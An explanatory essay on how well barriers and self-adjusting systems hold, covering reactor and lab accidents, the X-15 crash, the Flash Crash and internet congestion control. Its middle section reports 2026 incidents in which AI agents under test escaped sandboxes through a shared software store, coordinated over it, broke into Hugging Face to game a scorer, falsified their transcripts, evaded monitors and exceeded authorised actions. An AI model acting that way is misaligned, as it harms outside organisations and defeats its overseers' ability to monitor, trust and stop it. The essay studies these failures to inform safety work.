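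At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck and the operators misread it, which left the core uncovered, and about half the fuel melted. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure to about half of what the building was designed to withstand. The building's size helped because the gas had room to expand. The operators also restored cooling that evening, before the molten fuel could get through the reactor vessel. Most of the radioactive gas that escaped came from a neighbouring building connected by pipes to the reactor's cooling system.

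Chernobyl's designers had prepared for a broken pipe below the reactor but not for the explosion that threw off the reactor's lid, which weighed about 1,000 tonnes. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months, and radioactive material escaped for some ten days. A full containment building would have been expensive because a tall refuelling machine stood above the reactor, and it isn't certain that one like Three Mile Island's would have survived the blast.

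Fukushima's reactors had containment vessels, but the vessels depended on the same supplies as the reactors. A tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, which was designed for less than six, and cut off nearly all its electricity. Three cores melted, and no working system could cool the vessels around them. Steam and hydrogen built up until gas leaked out, probably through overheated seals. Operators tried to relieve the pressure, but the valves needed electricity and compressed air, so they had to improvise with portable equipment and open some by hand. The flood therefore disabled the cooling and weakened the barrier meant to protect the public if cooling failed.

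Hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings, including unit 4, whose reactor was shut down and contained no fuel. The operating company concluded that the gas in unit 4 had come from unit 3 through ventilation pipes the two shared. Units 5 and 6 avoided meltdown because one air-cooled generator in a separate building survived the flood and supplied both.

### Contents that do not look for a way out

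Most of these breaches came from poor maintenance, procedural mistakes or escape routes nobody had considered. The virus at Pirbright did not search the drain for weak joints or wait for the lorries. Hydrogen under pressure will leak through any weak seal, but it cannot learn from failed attempts or behave better when observed.

Contents that can search a barrier for gaps are much more likely to escape than contents that drift passively. Suppose a barrier has ten possible gaps, each open on one day in 100, and passive contents have a one in 100 chance of drifting through any open gap. Their chance of escape on a given day is about 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent. Contents that can check every gap will escape whenever one is open, so their daily chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. If the gaps open and close independently from day to day, the passive contents have about a 10 per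 cent chance of escaping within 100 days, while the searching contents are almost certain to escape.

In the laboratory record, a person with access comes closest to a system that searches for a way out. Spratt found no sign of sabotage at Pirbright, but judged it very difficult to stop a determined person from removing virus from any high-containment laboratory. One staff member could not remember the entry code to the containment area ever being changed, although the Institute had laid people off in 2005. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had posted the anthrax that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

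Something that searches for a way out can sometimes be contained. Few prisoners escape from well-run high-security prisons, for example. But the guards there know roughly what a prisoner can do, and they watch and respond instead of relying on the walls. A superintelligence might find gaps that its guards had not imagined, so the record of laboratories and reactors gives little reassurance about containing one.

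That record shows that a long period without a known leak is poor evidence that a barrier is sound, since the Pirbright drain probably leaked for months or years before anyone noticed. It doesn't show that containing something that searches for gaps is impossible, but engineers would have to look for the gaps themselves, by attacking the barrier as hard as they expect its contents to.

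## Have AI systems stayed inside the limits set for them?

In 2026, AI companies found that some of their models had searched for gaps in the barriers containing them, got through, and entered other organisations' computers. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers had told the models to attack something. To measure the worst a model can do, developers run these tests without the safeguards used in the public version and rely mostly on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, to protect everyone outside.

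### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet connection and could install extra software only from an internal store, which fetched it from outside. OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately.

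Both barriers depended on the store, which had a route to the internet and served many agents at once. The agents exploited the store's flaws to get online, found access keys that other people had left exposed, and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also used the store to leave messages for one another. This was a common-cause failure, because one shared service undermined both barriers.

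According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used this message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

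IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The company said the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

### Two months of warnings

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages in the store and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
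| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, discovered the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

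Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

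OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems. This was 12 days after the agents had returned to the internet and 55 days after they had first reached it through the store.

On 27 June, responders let the test continue even though they had found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. Of the decisions made, this one is the hardest to explain by a lack of information. OpenAI says that even after the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the messages.

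Staff saw agents break the rules and judged it tolerable, which is better evidence than the breach alone for the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe. The fact that leaders did not know also fits what Barkett and colleagues say about the division of work. But a single decision by on-call staff does not show that standards had been slipping for long.

OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet through the store again.

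### What the agents were trying to do

These models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators some evidence of the agents' aims. When METR reports that agents "believed" something, it relies largely on that text.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work.

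Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers. But METR found that they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to deceive it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

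OpenAI's account puts more weight than METR's on a search for solutions online. METR's account is based on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Both accounts show that an agent can do serious damage in pursuit of a test score, and METR found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face or to stay free.

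Training had encouraged this behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which makes it more likely to use the same methods again. OpenAI found cases in which a model was rewarded after breaking into part of its environment to complete a task. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The two statements may refer to different records, which matters because a monitor can catch misbehaviour only if its log is accurate.

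At least one agent chose not to join the attack. The copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the LessWrong forum quotes its reasoning, which judged another agent's activity to be malicious. The other 500 or so agents that used the board without joining the attack do not all count as refusals, since the vast majority of those active on the afternoon of 11 July did join. An agent could therefore recognise the limit and respect it, but one refusal offers little protection when hundreds of other agents go ahead.

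### Anthropic's tests and the British one

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own records. The company says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

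A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that helped run these tests, left them connected to the internet. Anthropic believed they had no internet access and told Claude so in its instructions. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and got into them with basic techniques.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents from evidence that had been in the transcripts all along. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

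Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that did 100,000 independent runs would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one such incident. The figure is also weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it has a chance to go outside its limits, because nobody has published how many of the runs gave it one.

Anthropic's first account stressed Claude's false belief that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. In a later, more critical assessment, Anthropic found "biased reasoning" in Mythos 5 during its incident. It could not trace this to a single cause in training, although such reasoning had become less common in its released models over time. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no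 permitted solution.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, announced on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so no barrier to the internet had failed. The model overstepped the limit on what it was authorised to do there.

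### A faster alarm and a slow stop

OpenAI tightened its research systems after July, but on 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, detection had taken 12 days.

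TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, and the state of California alleges that the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI had improved its ability to detect an escape much more than its ability to stop one.

In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to deal with this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job must ask permission each time it needs output from a model. When a person or a monitor orders a job to stop, Control Room starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request, much as the Swedish railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed. OpenAI put the mechanism in the central software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to be trusted with it.

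Each job that uses agents must also have an approved *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such documents an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### What the pauses were used for

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped work on the research model behind that month's attack. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to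 any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

During the September pause in training, OpenAI had its own agents attack its barriers. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that would take agents more effort to exploit.

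*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

OpenAI also tested its new monitors on a simulation of the July incident. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the developers had already studied the incident in detail, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitors would work in the next one. An earlier alarm would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

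A new rule may therefore matter more than the monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. In June the test continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule makes staff justify continuing, which NASA did not require before launching Challenger.

### Incidents the public did not hear about

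On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safeguards. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. The article notes that the 80 are losses of control reported by the company, not confirmed attacks. The complaint, which no court has tested, also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

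Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI laboratory had identified. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, the published incidents may give a poor idea of how often containment fails across the industry. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, a figure that became public only because the company went back through its records.

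Independent investigators could make such figures more reliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to have enough access to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give METR and three other organisations what it calls "deep access" to its models and systems. These organisations would still be working under agreements with the company they assess. One commenter on LessWrong argued that AI needs a body more like the American board that investigates air crashes, with full access and control over what it publishes.

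### Ordinary errors

These incidents can be seen as reassuring, because an open connection, a shared login and a gap in a network filter are familiar mistakes that engineers know how to deal with. The strongest remedy is physical isolation, since a model on a computer with no outside connection cannot log in to Hugging Face. OpenAI has partly done this by taking its most advanced training off the live internet and surrounding it with several layers of isolation. Less drastic measures may also help. In preliminary tests, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

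The other reading is that containment usually fails through ordinary errors, as it did at Pirbright, and that these agents, unlike a virus, look for such errors and share what they find. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

The first reading is right about the causes. These incidents did not depend on the theorem about containing arbitrary programs, and better engineering would have prevented most of them. But that remedy works only if nobody makes an ordinary mistake, which amounts to requiring perfect design. OpenAI's agents found new mistakes even in the strengthened environment. The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In May one agent tried to break through the store because it could not open the links in a spreadsheet task, and another left a note asking for a missing file on proteins.

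Physical isolation also becomes less practical once people start to use a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises OpenAI's November policy, which lets employees give models access to the wider internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure. For models with this access, the company relies more on training and monitoring. OpenAI has concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

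Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. InfoCom reports their argument that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Developers could raise the limits as confidence in the safeguards grows, and a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each limit. Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce these rules. Their preferred measure, based on how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

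## How have systems that adjust themselves behaved?

Engineers have been building machines that adjust their own settings since the 1950s, long before there were AI agents. Some of these machines have worked for decades, while others failed within minutes. The failures did not require deception or great intelligence, and in the worst of them the self-adjusting part did what its designers had specified.

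### Controllers that retune themselves

The hypothetical drone that flew along a line corrected its position by pushing back 1.5 times its error each second. Engineers call the 1.5 the controller's *gain*. Without correction the error x would double each second, so with correction it became 2x − 1.5x, or half its previous size. If the drone flies into air so dense that each push has four times the effect, the error becomes 2x − 6x = −4x, which puts the drone four times as far away on the other side of the line. In air so thin that each push has a quarter of its usual effect, the error becomes about 1.6x and the drone drifts off, and no single gain would keep it on the line in both the dense air and the thin air.

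Engineers can work out a suitable gain for each condition in advance and have the controller look it up, which is called *gain scheduling*. In *adaptive control*, the controller instead estimates how strongly the machine responds by observing its behaviour, and adjusts its own gain accordingly. If the drone moves four times as far as expected after a push, the controller can cut its gain to a quarter. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this idea back seven decades.

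An adaptive controller contains two feedback loops, one that corrects the machine's errors and another that adjusts the gain. The second loop can also be unstable or respond to a bad measurement.

### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that flew from dense air to the edge of space and back in about ten minutes. Its tail surfaces were powerful at low altitude but useless at the top of the climb, where the pilot steered with small rocket thrusters. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the Honeywell MH-96, the self-adjusting controller in the third of the three aircraft. The controller was meant to make the aircraft respond the same way at every speed and height, without measurements of the outside air or accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

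The MH-96 raised its gain until the control system began to tremble at a known frequency, a sign that it was nearly unstable. It then adjusted the gain to keep the trembling below a set size. In thin air, where the controls had little effect, the gain rose to its maximum. As the air thickened on the way down, the trembling should have grown, causing the system to lower the gain.

The MH-96, a self-adjusting controller in one of the three X-15s, worked well on most of its 65 flights, which began in December 1961. During re-entry, it damped the aircraft's swings before the air became dense, which the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s usually did not. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had altered its aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have flown it unaided. One X-15 pilot judged the MH-96 vastly superior above the atmosphere, partly because it could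 hold the aircraft's attitude for him. During the powered climb and after re-entry, he found that the aircraft handled about equally well with either kind of controller.

The gain was often wrong, though this seldom mattered. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could resemble the trembling and push the gain too low. Large signals could overload the electronics and hide the trembling, leaving the gain too high. On two flights this contributed to a brief loss of roll control.

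Both errors occurred on 15 November 1967, when Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to about 266,000 feet (81 kilometres). Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, and a later NASA review, which Barshi, Statler and Orr present in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 bomber releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
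| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin to swing back and forth at their top speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

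The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain down. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, where even the lowest gain gave acceptable handling. But the designers had also used the gain to control the automatic thrusters, which switched on when it averaged 90 per cent of its maximum and off when it fell to 60 per cent. The thrusters were therefore off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this. Adams apparently misread an instrument that had two modes, and steered the nose further from the direction of travel until the aircraft was flying sideways and began to spin.

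During the spin, the gain rose to its maximum. Adams's large commands and the fast rotation hid the trembling that should have reduced it. The aircraft recovered from the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air, but large commands again kept the gain from dropping. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, the fastest they could move. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. He could have reduced the gain by hand, but he had no warning of the fault and was being thrown about violently. The aircraft broke apart at roughly 60,000 feet, killing him.

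Thompson, who had flown the X-15, and Welsh attributed the accident only partly to adaptation. They wrote that separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster ones, would have prevented the final oscillation. "The system functioned as designed", they wrote, but the controller's design had not allowed for this combination of conditions. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the organisation. Managers had not required tests of the experiment's electrical equipment, and ground controllers told Adams that he was "looking real good" after they had seen signs of trouble. Barshi's team thinks the aircraft could very probably have been saved if ground control had ended the mission then.

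The controller's lowest gain was safe at every height, but its highest was dangerous in dense air, and no mechanism independent of the trembling signal forced the gain down.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes that accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Few crewed vehicles have had such a controller, so the absence of other fatal accidents is little evidence that they are safe.

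### Stable on paper

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the machine's structure, including roughly how directly its output followed its input. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued that this assumption is never quite true, because every real machine has small, fast effects that the model leaves out, such as the bending of a metal part or a short lag in a motor.

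In the journal version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated a simple machine with a small additional response that the controller's designer had ignored. This response was fast and heavily damped, so a slow test would hardly reveal it. When they gave the controller a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second), the machine went unstable within 20 seconds. It did not go unstable when the command was slightly larger but oscillated at half that frequency.

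A disturbance was harder to deal with. They held the command constant and added a small, regular oscillation to the measured output. The output seemed to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting for several hundred seconds until the system became unstable. This happened at every disturbance frequency they tried.

The drift follows from the rule for adjusting the gain. In a simple version, the gain changes at a rate equal to the error multiplied by a measured signal. If a disturbance makes the error a sin ωt and adds c sin ωt to the signal, their product is ac sin² ωt. A squared sine is never negative and averages one half, so the gain drifts by

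½ac per second

for as long as the disturbance lasts. If a and c are both 0.1, the drift is only 0.005 per second, but after 1,000 seconds the gain has moved by 5. Halving the disturbance halves both a and c, so the drift takes four times as long to do the same damage. Rohrs and colleagues found this inverse-square pattern too, and concluded that filtering the disturbance would only postpone the failure. The rule treats every error as a sign that the gain is wrong, including errors that no gain could remove.

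In the 1983 version, they wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. In the 1985 version, they limited this claim to the algorithms as published and acknowledged that working adaptive systems must differ from them in some way. The narrower claim was sensible, since adaptive controllers were already in use. Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in the field, explained part of the difference in a commentary printed with the paper. Practical systems often stopped adapting when the incoming data were uninformative, following what he called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

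### Repairs and certification

The proofs were correct, but like the proofs of verified software, they depended on assumptions that did not hold for real machines. Theorists responded by changing the adjustment rules. One change, the *dead zone*, stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise. Another, *projection*, keeps each gain within fixed limits. A third adds a leak that constantly pulls the gain back towards a default value. In the example above, a leak of 1 per cent per second would stop the drift at 0.005/0.01, or 0.5. Each change has a drawback. The leak, for instance, also pulls a correct gain away from its proper value.

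These changes kept the errors bounded, but designers also need to know how much unmodelled lag a controller can tolerate. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, says that finding practically useful margins for this lag remained an open problem long after the early 1980s. It offers a solution for linear systems whose internal states can all be measured. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, also offers one for such systems, using projection. *L1 adaptive control* describes another approach, which lets the controller's estimates change quickly but filters its commands so that it doesn't try to correct errors faster than the hardware can respond.

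Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the 1967 flight with a modern adaptive controller that allows for the limits of the control surfaces. The simulated aircraft recovered and completed the flight with this controller, but not with their reconstruction of the MH-96. Their claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller goes well beyond the evidence. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, whereas NASA found that the fault had lowered the gain and switched off the thrusters. Their simulation also could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

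Adaptive control is now common in industry, according to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), and aerospace engineers have taken a renewed interest in it. Research aircraft have flown with modern versions, and Boeing has used one in guided bombs. Civil aviation is far more cautious. Airliners generally rely on scheduled gains, which engineers can analyse and test one by one, and no airliner is known to have been certified with a main flight controller that keeps learning in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers have frozen before approval. Thompson and Welsh had already advised designers in 1970 to choose an adaptive controller only if it had clear advantages over a simpler one.

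### The Flash Crash

A financial market contains thousands of programs that adjust to one another, and no single designer chose how they interact. By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices had already fallen about 4 per cent. They then dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official report that September.

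A mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund used a program set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, paced by price and time as well as volume, had taken more than five hours.

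| New York time | E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts. The price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rise by only about 200. The price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The price reaches 1,056, and the exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
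| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |

High-frequency traders, whose fast programs hold contracts only briefly, passed contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Its target was to sell about 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so if the same contracts changed hands twice as often, the target would double, even if nobody new wanted to buy. The program used volume as a measure of how much selling the market could absorb, but the value of waiting offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of its level that morning.

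The trouble spread to individual shares, where many automated traders had paused or withdrawn because prices were moving too strangely to be relied on. Some of the remaining offers were never meant to be accepted. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, briefly fell from about $40 to one cent, and a few other shares sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

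People still disagree about the cause. The exchange that runs the E-mini market objected that the fund sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. The official figures support this, since the fund had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. The data company Nanex blamed high-frequency traders, and said the fund's program had mostly waited for buyers instead of accepting whatever price they offered. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who had access to the regulators' trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell, and concluded that they made the crash worse but did not cause it.

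In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash. He had placed large sell orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept, so other programs reacted to a supply that did not exist. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, as this is known, in 2016. But he had switched off his main program by about 2:40, before the steepest fall, so he can hardly have been the only cause.

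These explanations are compatible. Traders were nervous and buyers were few, which left the market vulnerable to a large sale, and the programs' responses to one another made the fall much steeper. The recovery supports this view, because the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, so its sales were not enough to keep the price down once buyers had returned.

### Do trading halts work?

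The five-second pause appears to have given buyers time to return. Regulators therefore extended the idea to individual shares, starting in June 2010. Under the present system, introduced from 2013, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. At its lowest point in the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index had fallen about 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent needed for a halt under the old rules. Now trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

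The results have been mixed. On 24 August 2015 a sharp fall at the opening set off 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders could not easily value a fund while some of its shares were halted. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The halts protected each security separately but cut off information traders needed to price the others. The exchanges later changed their procedures for reopening trading.

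China had a worse experience with the trading halts it introduced in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. The two limits were so close together that investors had reason to sell before the market reached the second one, which economists call a *magnet effect*. Regulators suspended the system after four days.

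In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the American 7 per cent halt took effect on four days, and prices did not go on to fall by 13 per cent on any of them. A working group that included the exchanges judged that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts, so this is moderate evidence at best. Together, the cases suggest that a halt helps when it gives people time to gather information and doesn't give them a reason to rush.

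### How the internet avoided collapse

In October 1986 the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, published his explanation and remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

Computers on the internet divide data into packets and resend a packet if no acknowledgement arrives from the receiver in time. Routers pass the packets along, hold them in a queue when a line is busy, and discard new arrivals when the queue is full. In 1986, long queues delayed the acknowledgements, so computers resent packets that were often still on their way. The copies made the queues longer, which led to more copies, and much of the traffic on the full lines was duplicates. As in the Flash Crash, each program followed a reasonable rule that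 made the shared problem worse.

Jacobson changed how computers responded to a missing acknowledgement. They started slowly and estimated more carefully how long to wait before resending. Most importantly, each computer limited how many packets it had in transit. If all went well, it raised this limit by one packet per *round trip*, the time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. If a packet was lost, it cut the limit, by half in the basic version.

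Suppose two computers share a line that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one sends 80 while the other sends 20. When the line overflows, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip, and after 25 round trips they reach 65 and 35 and fill the line again. After the next cut and recovery, they send 57.5 and 42.5. The difference between them halves each time, from 60 to 30 to 15, so the computers approach equal shares without communicating with each other. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain proved a general version of this result in 1989. If both computers instead raised their rates by the same percentage, the first would always send four times as much as the second.

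The rule stabilised the whole network for several reasons. A lost packet usually meant that a queue on its route was full, so the computers that received this warning were adding to the congestion. Cutting by half reduced the load quickly however many computers there were, as long as most of them received the warning. Jacobson argued that a congested queue grows exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast. The slow increase then gave each computer a round trip to see the effect of one change before making the next.

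Jacobson's rule needed no central controller or forecast of traffic, but it did need wide adoption. It spread quickly because programmers included it in the Berkeley version of Unix, which many connected computers used. The internet has since grown enormously without another known collapse on that scale.

The rule works less well when packet loss is a misleading sign of congestion. Interference on a wireless link can destroy packets when there is no congestion, and computers then send more slowly than they need to. Very large queues postpone the first loss, so senders keep speeding up while delays grow to a second or more. Engineers named this *bufferbloat* around 2010 and have since designed routers that signal congestion earlier. A program that ignores the rule can also take more than its share, so the network still depends partly on cooperation.

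### What separated success from failure

Some of these systems stayed stable even though none could predict what would happen to it. The quality of the signals they relied on helps explain why others failed. A lost packet usually meant congestion, but high trading volume did not mean that buyers were plentiful, and a lack of visible trembling in the X-15's controls did not mean that the gain was safe. In both failures, the signal was reliable in normal conditions but became misleading under stress, when it mattered most. Sarao's false orders show that people can also corrupt a signal deliberately.

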